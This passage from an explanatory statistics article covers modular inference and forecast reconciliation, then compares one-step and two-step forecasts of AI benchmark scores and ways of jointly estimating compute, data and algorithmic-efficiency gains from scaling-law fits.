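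*Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) studies two methods that need only optimization. One approximates the cut posterior with a normal distribution centred near the ordinary two-step estimate. The other is a bootstrap that gives every observation a random weight, refits the first module, uses the result to refit the second, and repeats with new weights.

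The bootstrap can also help when the model's assumptions about noise are wrong. The cut posterior relies on those assumptions, including whether errors in the two datasets are independent. Pompe and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which those errors had a covariance of 0.5 and the second module's errors had twice the assumed variance. Ranges meant to contain the sum of θ₁ and θ₂ 95 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time when they came from the normal approximation to the cut posterior, and 94 per cent when they came from the bootstrap. The bootstrap came closer because it applies the same random weights in both steps, which preserves the dependence between the two datasets' errors.

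These results come from datasets of 1,000 observations. Pompe and colleagues suggest that the cut posterior itself may be preferable in small samples, where neither shortcut has much justification. In the HPV data, which cover 13 countries, the cut posterior was skewed, and a normal approximation cannot reproduce that skew.

### Making separate forecasts add up

An analyst can also keep the models unchanged and adjust only their forecasts. Suppose an insurer forecasts costs of $60 million for motor policies and $30 million for home policies, which sum to $90 million, while a model fitted to total costs predicts $100 million. Forecast reconciliation adjusts all three figures so that the motor and home forecasts sum to the total, using the covariance of the forecast errors to determine the size of each adjustment.

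Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) derived a widely used version called minimum-trace reconciliation. Write ŷ for the column of original forecasts, W for the covariance matrix of their errors, and S for the matrix that builds every series from the parts. The reconciled forecasts are

ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ

With the total listed first, then motor and home, the rows of S are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the original forecasts are unbiased, this formula gives the smallest sum of error variances of any linear adjustment that keeps them unbiased. That sum is the trace of the adjusted forecasts' error covariance matrix, which explains the method's name.

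For a single total and its parts, the calculation is simple. Call the total forecast minus the sum of the parts the gap, which is $10 million here. Each reconciled forecast is

original forecast − gap × (covariance of its error with the gap) / (variance of the gap)

Suppose the error variances are 5 for the total, 4 for motor and 1 for home, in squared millions of dollars. If the errors are independent, the gap has a variance of 10. The total therefore falls by $5 million, motor rises by $4 million and home rises by $1 million. The table shows how correlated errors change the result:

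| Errors | Total | Motor | Home | Error variance of new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $95.0m | $64.0m | $31.0m | 2.5 |
| Motor and home correlated at 0.625 | $96.0m | $64.2m | $31.8m | 3.0 |
| Total correlated at 0.45 with each part | $95.0m | $65.0m | $30.0m | 4.0 |

In the second row, the motor and home forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, so their sum is less reliable and the total moves less. In the last row, the home forecast doesn't move, because when it is too high, the total forecast tends to be too high by the same amount, so the gap contains no information about the home forecast's error. The variance of the total also falls much less, because reconciliation cannot remove an error that all the forecasts share.

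This limits how much reconciliation could have improved forecasts of euro-area inflation. Twelve months ahead, Hendry and Hubrich's direct forecasts had an error of 0.740 percentage points, and their summed forecasts had an error of 0.880. If the forecasts were unbiased and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the best weighted average would have had an error of about 0.71. If the correlation were 0.84, including the summed forecasts would not have reduced the error below that of the direct forecasts.

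For a product, the same method works on logarithms. Reconciling the small insurer's two component estimates with its direct estimate of the total gives exactly the same figures as the joint fit, provided the errors in their logarithms are independent and have equal variance. Like the joint fit, reconciliation moves a sound forecast of the total towards a biased one if the claim files miss the largest claims.

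The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because even 20 series require 210 variances and covariances. Wickramasuriya and colleagues therefore use an estimate that shrinks the correlations towards zero. They also assume that the matrix for longer horizons is a multiple of the one-step matrix, which will be wrong if errors grow faster in one component than in another.

### What each method needs

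| Method | Information needed | Judgement or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | One estimate of θ₁, and Y₂ | The error in θ₁ is negligible |
| Cut posterior | Many draws of θ₁, and Y₂ | The first module is sound without help from Y₂ |
| Full posterior | Both datasets and both models | Both modules, and the link between them, are sound |
| Semi-modular inference | Both datasets, both models and a rule for the feedback | The first module is sound, and the rule suits the quantity of interest |
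| Reconciliation | Forecasts of every series and their error covariance | The forecasts are unbiased and past errors are a guide to future ones |

When different organisations hold the data, limits on sharing can determine whether components are fitted jointly or separately. A hospital might be unable to share patient records but able to share draws of θ₁ from its own model. Another team can then use those draws and its own data to calculate a cut posterior.

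Jacob and colleagues show that the second team can sometimes recover the full posterior too, by weighting each draw of θ₁ in proportion to the probability of Y₂ at that value. This works only if the feedback is mild. In the biased-sample example, the centre of the full posterior is almost five standard deviations from the centre of the first module's posterior. Even 10,000 draws would probably include none that far out, so the team would need access to the original data or the first model's likelihood.

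## Are AI benchmark scores better forecast in one step or two?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and an AI model's score is usually the share it gets right. A forecaster can use a direct fit, which is a single curve that predicts the score from training compute or the model's release date. The forecaster can also predict an intermediate measure of the model's ability, then convert that measure into a score with a "score curve". This two-step method is a separate fit because researchers usually fit the steps one at a time.

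The usual intermediate measures are:

- Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Researchers can measure it on ordinary text or only on a benchmark's correct answers.
- Elo rating, which comes from a website called Chatbot Arena. Users compare answers from two models and pick the better one, and each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents.
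- A general capability factor, which is a weighted average of a model's scores on many benchmarks. The weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call it the first principal component, or PC-1.

Measures such as loss are attractive because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Scores start near chance, then climb, and finally level off near the maximum. Loss keeps falling even while scores are near chance, so it can show progress that isn't visible in the scores.

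### How a small error grows on an S-shaped curve

Forecasters often describe the score curve with a sigmoid function. If x is the intermediate measure,

score = b + a × p, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here b is the score at the bottom of the curve, a is the height of the climb, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The number p is the fraction of the climb completed. Differentiating gives the slope:

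slope = a × k × p × (1 − p)

A small error in x changes the predicted score by roughly that error times the slope. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted such a curve to HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Their curve is

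accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + e^(−12.74(loss − 0.77)))

Suppose a forecaster predicts a loss of 0.77 and the true loss is 0.79. The curve gives an accuracy of 62.5 per cent for the predicted loss and 57.9 per cent for the true one, an error of 4.6 points. If the forecaster instead predicts 0.55 and the true loss is 0.57, the two accuracies are 94.8 and 93.7 per cent. The same error of 0.02 in loss then produces an accuracy error of only 1.1 points.

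This slope is the sensitivity in Murphy and Topel's correction for two-step estimates. If the errors in the two steps are independent,

variance of the score forecast ≈ slope² × variance of the intermediate forecast + variance from the score curve

A forecaster who treats the predicted loss as exact drops the first term, which matters most when models are halfway to solving a benchmark.

Some intermediate measures make the problem worse because they vary so little. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of loss that also accounts for the wrong answers. On PIQA, which has two answer choices per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and 0.65 to 83 per cent accuracy. For their larger target model, an error of 0.6 per cent in this measure led to an error of 2.9 per cent in accuracy, although the score curve alone was off by only 0.9 per cent.

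The errors from the two steps can also cancel. The table gives some of Bhagia and colleagues' relative errors for a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in forecasts that use the loss on correct answers.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the actual loss | Error in accuracy, given the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
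| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low, and the total error was about 10 points. On Social IQa, the errors partly offset each other, so the chained forecast was better than one based on the actual loss. CommonsenseQA had the largest error in loss here but a modest error in accuracy, because its score curve is shallow. Even at the curve's midpoint, an error of 0.02 in loss changes the predicted accuracy by less than one point.

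A direct fit also has trouble where scores climb steeply, since placing the climb at slightly the wrong amount of compute produces a large error. But the forecaster chooses its parameters based on errors in the score. A forecaster who fits loss instead treats an error of 0.02 as equally bad everywhere, even though it matters four times as much in one part of the HellaSwag example as in the other.

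### 130 runs with one training recipe

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two routes under controlled conditions. The researchers, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For the main comparison, they used 20 tokens of training text per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word). Their direct formula is a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

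−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two parameters. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 6 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log(accuracy) by 0.63, so five successive increases raise the score to 17, 33, 49, 64 and 75 per cent. The gains grow at first and then shrink.

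Krajewski and colleagues also tested a more flexible direct formula, a "broken" power law whose exponent can change at one point. Their two-stage forecasts predicted loss from compute, then converted it to accuracy with either a straight line or a sigmoid (which they call logistic). They fitted every method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the accuracy of larger runs, with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

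| Method | Mean relative error on larger models | Mean absolute error | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.96% | 1.5 points | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 points | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 6.35% | 4.7 points | 0.974 |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted curve accounts for. On the larger models, the direct fits had less than half the error of the two-stage fits.

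Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors compounding between the stages. They write that the two-stage models often fit the training data better but still forecast worse. In their results, however, both two-stage methods fit worse on average than both direct methods, with a lower average R² and a larger typical error on the fitted runs. The sigmoid version does fit better than the broken power law on ARC-Challenge, the example they illustrate.

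If the two-stage curves already fit the small models less well, part of the problem may be that the curves had the wrong shape, rather than that errors compounded. A straight line from loss to accuracy, for example, can't follow an S-shaped curve. To separate the two explanations, we would need the error of each stage on its own, as in the Bhagia table above.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Another table in the paper, with the same compute cutoff, gives average relative errors across all twelve benchmarks of 4.72 per cent for the power law and 4.96 per cent for the broken power law. These averages include programming and mathematics tests with errors of around 10 per cent. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the averages are 1.9 and 3.1 per cent, close to the figures in the comparison with two-stage fits. That comparison may therefore cover mostly easier tests, although the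 paper describes it as an average over all benchmarks.

The power law also works only once a model scores above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. They report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, so the comparison covers only central forecasts.

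### Extra data for the score curve

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with models that also shared one recipe. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes with four amounts of training data each, using less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train two larger target models. They predicted loss from model size and amount of training data, then accuracy from loss. Across eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter target and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter target. On four of the benchmarks, the predictions for both targets were within about two points.

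They also merged the two formulas into a single function that predicts accuracy directly from model size and data. The merged function did worse on four of the eight benchmarks. They report average errors above 30 points for both targets, so some of the failures must have been very large. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted function did not depend on model size.

The researchers could measure loss and accuracy at every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training), which gave the two-step route about 1,400 pairs for fitting the four parameters of its score curve. The one-step route had to fit the seven parameters of its merged function to only 16 finished models, because the formula for model size and data describes completed runs. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the 1,400 pairs contain less information than 1,400 separate models would, but they cover much more of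 the curve than 16 points do.

This comparison therefore shows that a complicated direct formula does badly with little data, but not that Krajewski's two-parameter formula would have done badly. But a formula based on compute alone would have had another problem, because the ladder's training data ranged from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, and two models trained with equal compute can have different losses if one is smaller and trained for longer. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this by fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters in their main comparison. When they let it vary, they used a version of their formula with separate terms for model size and data, which had a relative error of 6.4 per cent on held-out runs.

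Changing the intermediate measure affected accuracy about as much as changing the method often does. When Bhagia and colleagues used loss on a general collection of web text instead of loss on the correct answers, the average errors fell to about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. They still preferred loss on the correct answers, partly because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least noisy scores. A forecaster who picks the best measure after seeing the results will tend to overestimate how well it will do next time.

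Averaging across benchmarks makes forecasting easier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, built a collection of 104 models and used it to predict the average error rate over 17 tasks. They fitted one curve to predict loss from compute and the amount of training data, and another to predict the average error rate from loss. Together, the curves predicted the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of that model's training compute.

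Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks harder to predict than the average across tasks. Averaging smooths out noise in single tests and flattens the curve relating loss to performance. If 17 tasks have their steepest sections at different losses, few are steep at any one loss, so an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted average less than it would a single task's prediction.

Fitting the curves separately also let them use more compute on the curve that needed it most. They fitted the loss curve to five small models. For the curve from loss to error rate, they added a 1.4-billion-parameter model because the small models gave too little information about performance on the tasks. This raised the total compute about elevenfold.

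### Tests that small models fail

A direct fit can go badly wrong near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, because low scores barely identify how steep the curve is. Suppose one model scores 1 per cent and another, trained with ten times the compute, scores 2 per cent. A sigmoid from zero to 100 per cent that passes through both points predicts 14 per cent after a further thousandfold increase in compute. If the second score had been 3 per cent, the prediction would have been 47 per cent. On a test with a few hundred questions, a one-point difference can easily be luck.

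van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a real example. A direct sigmoid fitted to the two smallest models in a family called Qwen2.5 predicted nearly 100 per cent for the largest on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true figure was 12 per cent.

They also tested a two-stage forecast on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems, using a ladder of models called Delphi. The intermediate measure was the loss on written solutions to the problems. When they fitted both stages to small models only, the forecast for the largest model was wrong by 16 to 24 points, predicting almost zero when the true accuracy was 25.9 per cent. Loss kept improving as the models grew, but the curve relating loss to accuracy still had to be fitted to scores near zero.

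Adding eleven stronger models from outside the ladder fixed the score curve, since their scores showed where accuracy climbs. But the overall forecasts were poor, because the loss predictions were slightly wrong and the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve. A company training the most capable model would have no stronger models to add.

van Adrichem and colleagues propose making the benchmark easier instead. They give the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and increase the amount of help in small steps until even weak models score above zero. They then fit one formula to accuracy at every combination of compute and help, and read off the prediction for no help at all. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each word. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, this version came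 within 3 points of the true accuracy, while a standard direct fit to the same models was 13 points too low.

This version had an average error of 3.3 points across nine choices of which models to fit, with several copies of most models trained from different random starting points. With only the original copy at each compute level, the error rose to 10.2 points. The two-stage forecasts also used single copies, so it is fairer to compare their errors of 16 to 24 points with 10.2. Hinting still did better, but much of its accuracy came from the repeated training runs, which reduced the noise.

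### Public models from many developers

Forecasters outside AI companies can't train a series of increasingly large models with the same architecture, data and training methods as the next frontier system, so they have to use public results from models that differ in these respects. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 such models and six benchmarks. Each method used either compute or release date to predict the benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting an Elo rating or PC-1, the first principal component of benchmark scores.

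The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They tested each route on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They measured error only for frontier models, meaning those that outscored every model with an earlier date or less compute. The table gives the root mean squared error on a score scale of 0 to 1, so 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points.

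| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting scores from date through PC-1 gave the lowest error, about a third less than forecasting them directly from date. With compute as the input, going through PC-1 helped only a little, and going through Elo gave the worst result in the table.

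The poor result for compute and Elo probably came from predicting Elo from compute, since Elo itself predicted scores fairly well. When Pimpale and colleagues gave each model's actual Elo rating to the score curve, the error across all models was 0.080, compared with 0.068 for PC-1 and 0.102 for compute. The relationship between compute and Elo was close to a straight line over the full dataset, but a forecaster working with only the earliest models has few frontier points to fit the line to.

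The small number of frontier models limits what we can learn from the whole table. With 38 models in four groups, each test group has only nine or ten models, and fewer still are at the frontier. Some groups cover only two months, and the researchers dropped any group that had no frontier models. They warn that the frontier errors are noisier than the errors for all models. The difference between 0.105 and 0.119 is so small that it could easily disappear if a few models were different.

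PC-1 also has an advantage that may not carry over to other kinds of tests. It combines scores on question-answering benchmarks, and the backtest predicted scores on benchmarks from the same leaderboard. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well AI agents would perform longer tasks, such as fixing software. They used date and Elo because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models, while developers no longer disclosed training compute for most of them.

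They made two forecasts for most tasks. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumes a simple scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. The "high-elicitation" one uses the best results that anyone has published. For January 2026, their forecasts were:

| Benchmark | Task | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 54% | 87% |
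| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | none |

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The high-elicitation forecast was about six points higher, a reasonable miss for a forecast made almost a year earlier. The low-elicitation forecast is harder to check because it is for scores on the researchers' own scaffold, which has a limit of 50 messages per task.

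The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice between forecasting in one step or two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. This 29-point gap is much larger than any difference in the backtest table. A curve from Elo to the score assigns both results the same level of ability, so the forecaster has to decide separately how much effort future developers will put into scaffolds.

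The assumed maximum score can also be wrong. Pimpale and colleagues let the SWE-bench curve rise to 100 per cent. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, so the real maximum for a model that hasn't seen the answers may be below the forecast of 87 per cent. A direct fit that assumed the same maximum would have the same problem.

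The forecasts had wide intervals. For example, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the RE-Bench expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Their backtests give little evidence on whether such wide intervals are calibrated.

### Why the studies disagree

In Krajewski's experiments, compute predicted ability very well because the models shared the same training recipe and ratio of data to model size. The two-stage forecast predicted loss from the same runs that the direct fit used to predict accuracy. The additional step could therefore add error without adding much information, unless the loss data included extra observations.

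Among public models, compute is a worse guide to ability, because newer methods get more ability from the same number of operations. Release date reflects both better methods and growth in compute, but there are very few frontier models at any date. A two-step forecast can fit the score curve to all the models, including those far from the frontier, and use the frontier models only to predict the intermediate measure. This is probably why PC-1 and Elo helped in forecasts from release date.

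Bhagia's checkpoints and van Adrichem's reference models also added data for the score curve. The checkpoints helped because the small models' scores had already begun to rise along the curve. The reference models made the curve more accurate but could not reduce errors in predicted loss. Extra data therefore help a two-step forecast only if they improve the step that causes most of the error.

None of these five studies fitted both stages together. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their merged function to accuracy alone, without the measured losses, so it is a direct fit. Van Adrichem's hinted formula covers compute and help jointly, but it was also fitted only to accuracy scores.

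In the simplest case, fitting both stages together would change nothing. Suppose researchers have measured the loss L and the score S of every model, and the score depends on compute C only through the measured loss. The probability of the data is then

p(L | C) × p(S | L)

The two factors share no parameters, so fitting them jointly gives the same curves as fitting them separately. The same is true of claim counts and claim sizes in the standard insurance model.

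A joint fit could help when some models have scores but no measured loss, as with models whose developers don't release them. It could also help when the curves have slightly the wrong shape and the forecaster cares mainly about the score. If g is the curve from compute to loss and f is the curve from loss to score, the forecaster could choose both to minimise

Σ (L − g(C))² / v₁ + Σ (S − f(g(C)))² / v₂

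where v₁ and v₂ set how much an error in each measurement counts. The second sum makes the loss curve pay attention to scores, so an error in loss counts for more where the score curve is steep. Making v₂ very small turns this into a direct fit to the scores, and making it very large leaves g almost as it would be in a separate fit. Noisy scores could also pull the loss curve away from accurate loss measurements, which is the kind of feedback that a cut posterior prevents. Krajewski and colleagues have published the losses and benchmark results from all their runs, so other researchers could compare the three procedures on the same models.

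## How can compute, data and algorithmic efficiency be estimated together?

Researchers can count an AI model's parameters and training tokens, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from the model's performance. If a new model does better than an old one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, its training methods were presumably more efficient. A joint fit makes this comparison across many models at once by estimating how performance depends on size, data and publication date.

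### Adding time to the loss formula

Most of these fits start from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which gives a language model's loss L as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms fall as N and D grow.

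Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is

C ≈ 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, add better methods to this formula by treating them as if they made the model and its data larger. If t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are yearly growth rates,

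effective N = N × e^(nt)

effective D = D × e^(dt)

Substituting these into the loss formula multiplies the second term by e^(−αnt) and the third by e^(−βdt). The fit estimates how fast the two terms shrink each year, p = αn and q = βd. Dividing by the exponents then gives n = p/α and d = q/β. Compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods make effective compute grow at the sum of the two rates, and

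doubling time of effective compute = ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

The central estimates are α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036. These give n = 0.06 and d = 0.90, a total of 0.96 a year, and a doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Dividing by the exponents has a large effect because, when β is small, lowering the loss a little takes a lot more data. Even a slow yearly improvement in loss therefore counts as a large gain in effective data.

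### A joint fit to 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the standard text collections WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 had all the information needed for the formula. Papers often report several similar models, so the main analysis uses at most three per paper, which excludes about 50 more.

They compared around 90 specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a formula to all the models except one and predicts the one left out. Their preferred specification uses separate values of A and B for each text collection but the same exponents and yearly gains for all of them. It leaves out E, which they could not estimate well from their data. Its average squared error was 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the best-scoring specification, which has two more parameters.

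The preferred fit gives a median doubling time of 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten specifications that did best in cross-validation gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Ho uses updated data and reports an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate.

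Cross-validation did little to narrow this range because it measures how well a specification predicts loss, and specifications with very different rates of efficiency growth can predict loss about equally well. Cross-validation is also a weaker test than a backtest because it can use models from 2023 to predict the loss of one from 2015.

### Why the total is more certain than its parts

The fit does not show whether better methods mainly reduced the need for parameters or for data. The 95 per cent interval for p runs from −0.058 to 0.032 and the one for q from −0.002 to 0.080, so either gain could be zero, but the gain in effective compute is clearly positive.

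When N and D are fixed, the loss falls each year by p times the second term plus q times the third. For the smallest model and dataset in the sample, the fitted terms are about 2.5 and 2.2, so raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by slightly more than 0.01 leaves the predicted loss about the same. The data mostly determine the sum of p and q, and errors in the two tend to offset each other. The sum was positive in 95.2 per cent of 1,000 bootstrap resamples. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, we would expect about 90 per cent.

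Ho's essay adds that small changes to the optimisation settings sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the estimate for compute was much more stable. Forecasters can therefore trust the combined rate more than either part, but they have little basis for predicting what happens if developers run short of data.

Compute and time can offset each other in the same way. Suppose performance P rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, x, and with time:

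P = a + kx + bt

Here k is the value of more compute and b is the yearly gain from better methods at fixed compute. If every model lies on a trend in which x grows by g a year from a starting value x₀, then

P = a + kx₀ + (kg + b)t

The data determine only the total, kg + b. If the estimate of k is too high by δ, an estimate of b that is too low by gδ fits equally well. The forecast also stays right for as long as compute keeps growing at g. If growth changes to g′, the yearly error in the forecast is

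(k + δ)g′ + (b − gδ) − (kg′ + b) = (g′ − g)δ

A forecaster who overestimates the effect of compute will therefore predict too sharp a slowdown when compute growth slows, and one who underestimates it will predict too mild a slowdown. A backtest may not reveal either error, because all these combinations of k and b forecast equally well if compute grew steadily in both the fitting and test periods.

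Some models use much more compute than others released at the same time, and this scatter around the trend lets a regression separate k from b. The standard error of k is inversely proportional to the scatter. A dataset limited to frontier models has little scatter, so it gives a good estimate of the total trend but a poor estimate of how much of it comes from compute and how much from methods.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, study this problem for model size and data. Suppose every training run uses r tokens per parameter, so D = rN. If α and β are equal, the loss formula becomes

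L = E + (A + B/r^α) / N^α

The runs then determine only the combined coefficient in the bracket, not A and B separately. In the original Chinchilla fit, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. These values differ enough to separate A and B in principle, but they are so close that the estimates are very sensitive to noise. A formula fitted to such runs can match them well and still predict poorly for a model with a different ratio of data to size.

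They tested this on models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, while the other combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data. The first design fitted its own training runs better, but on new models the second had a lower typical error, 0.156 against 0.237, and did better in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, with 100 times as much compute, the recommended model would be about 5 times larger under the first design and about 23 times larger under the second.

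The advantage of wider designs may not carry over to larger models. In comparisons using results from ten public collections, some with models of more than a billion parameters, the wider designs did better only about half the time. Many of the designs researchers use are narrow. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the study's test for sufficient variety, including Bhagia's ladder, though most failed by a modest margin.

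These experiments varied size and data, not calendar time, but the algebra suggests a similar remedy for compute and time. To estimate k well, a forecaster needs models trained with similar methods but very different amounts of compute.

### When laboratories with better methods choose differently

Compute varies by more than eight orders of magnitude across the models in Ho's 2024 sample. But developers chose how much compute to use, and their choices may depend on how good their methods were. The formula can't account for this dependence because it assumes that all models from the same date are equally efficient.

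*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyzes a simplified case where only data limit the loss. If laboratories with better methods also use more data than their contemporaries, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. The estimate of the exponent β is then too high and that of the yearly trend q too low, so the fit understates progress in efficiency. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the fit overstates it.

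Either pattern is plausible. A laboratory with strong engineers may be good at both collecting data and designing algorithms, but a laboratory with better algorithms may be able to collect less data than its rivals and still release the leading model.

Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's sample, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year. The fit estimated annual growth of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

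Whitfill also compares the exponents. Controlled experiments, which use the same methods throughout, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho's fit gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is q/β, correcting β alone would cut the rate by a factor of about nine. Whitfill describes this estimate as very much a first pass.

Selection probably explains only part of the gap between the exponents. By Whitfill's formula, it could explain the whole gap only if a laboratory with ten times as much data as its contemporaries used that data about eight times less efficiently, on average. The factor of nine also leaves q unchanged, but in his model the errors in β and q offset each other, as those in k and b do above. Correcting β from 0.04 to 0.37 would make q negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year, and they grew much faster. A negative q would mean that methods got worse over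 the decade in which transformers replaced earlier language models, which seems unlikely.

Ho and colleagues offer a different explanation for their low exponents. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, a range in which formulas with high and low exponents have similar slopes. If this explanation is right, an exponent estimated from those models may still be a poor guide to much larger ones.

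Ho accepts that the criticism could be "quite a devastating rebuttal", but still finds growth of several times a year plausible because different kinds of evidence support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark with about the same training compute, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Agreement between the statistical estimates is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use public models and share the selection problem. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or data in which an outside event changed a laboratory's compute but not its methods.

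### When gains depend on the amount of compute

Ho's preferred formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of parameters and data at every scale. Ho's fit implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly the decade to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by trying to reproduce the historical gains in experiments.

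Researchers took a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and replaced its modern parts one at a time with older versions. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers largely replaced, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold. The effects of some improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying their separate estimates overstated the total almost threefold.

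The advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and divided the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
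| Training on more data relative to model size, as the Chinchilla law recommends | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two innovations make up 88 per cent of the total gain in logarithmic terms, and both gains grow with scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold. The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The difference could come from better data, untested innovations, or errors in the extrapolated curves.

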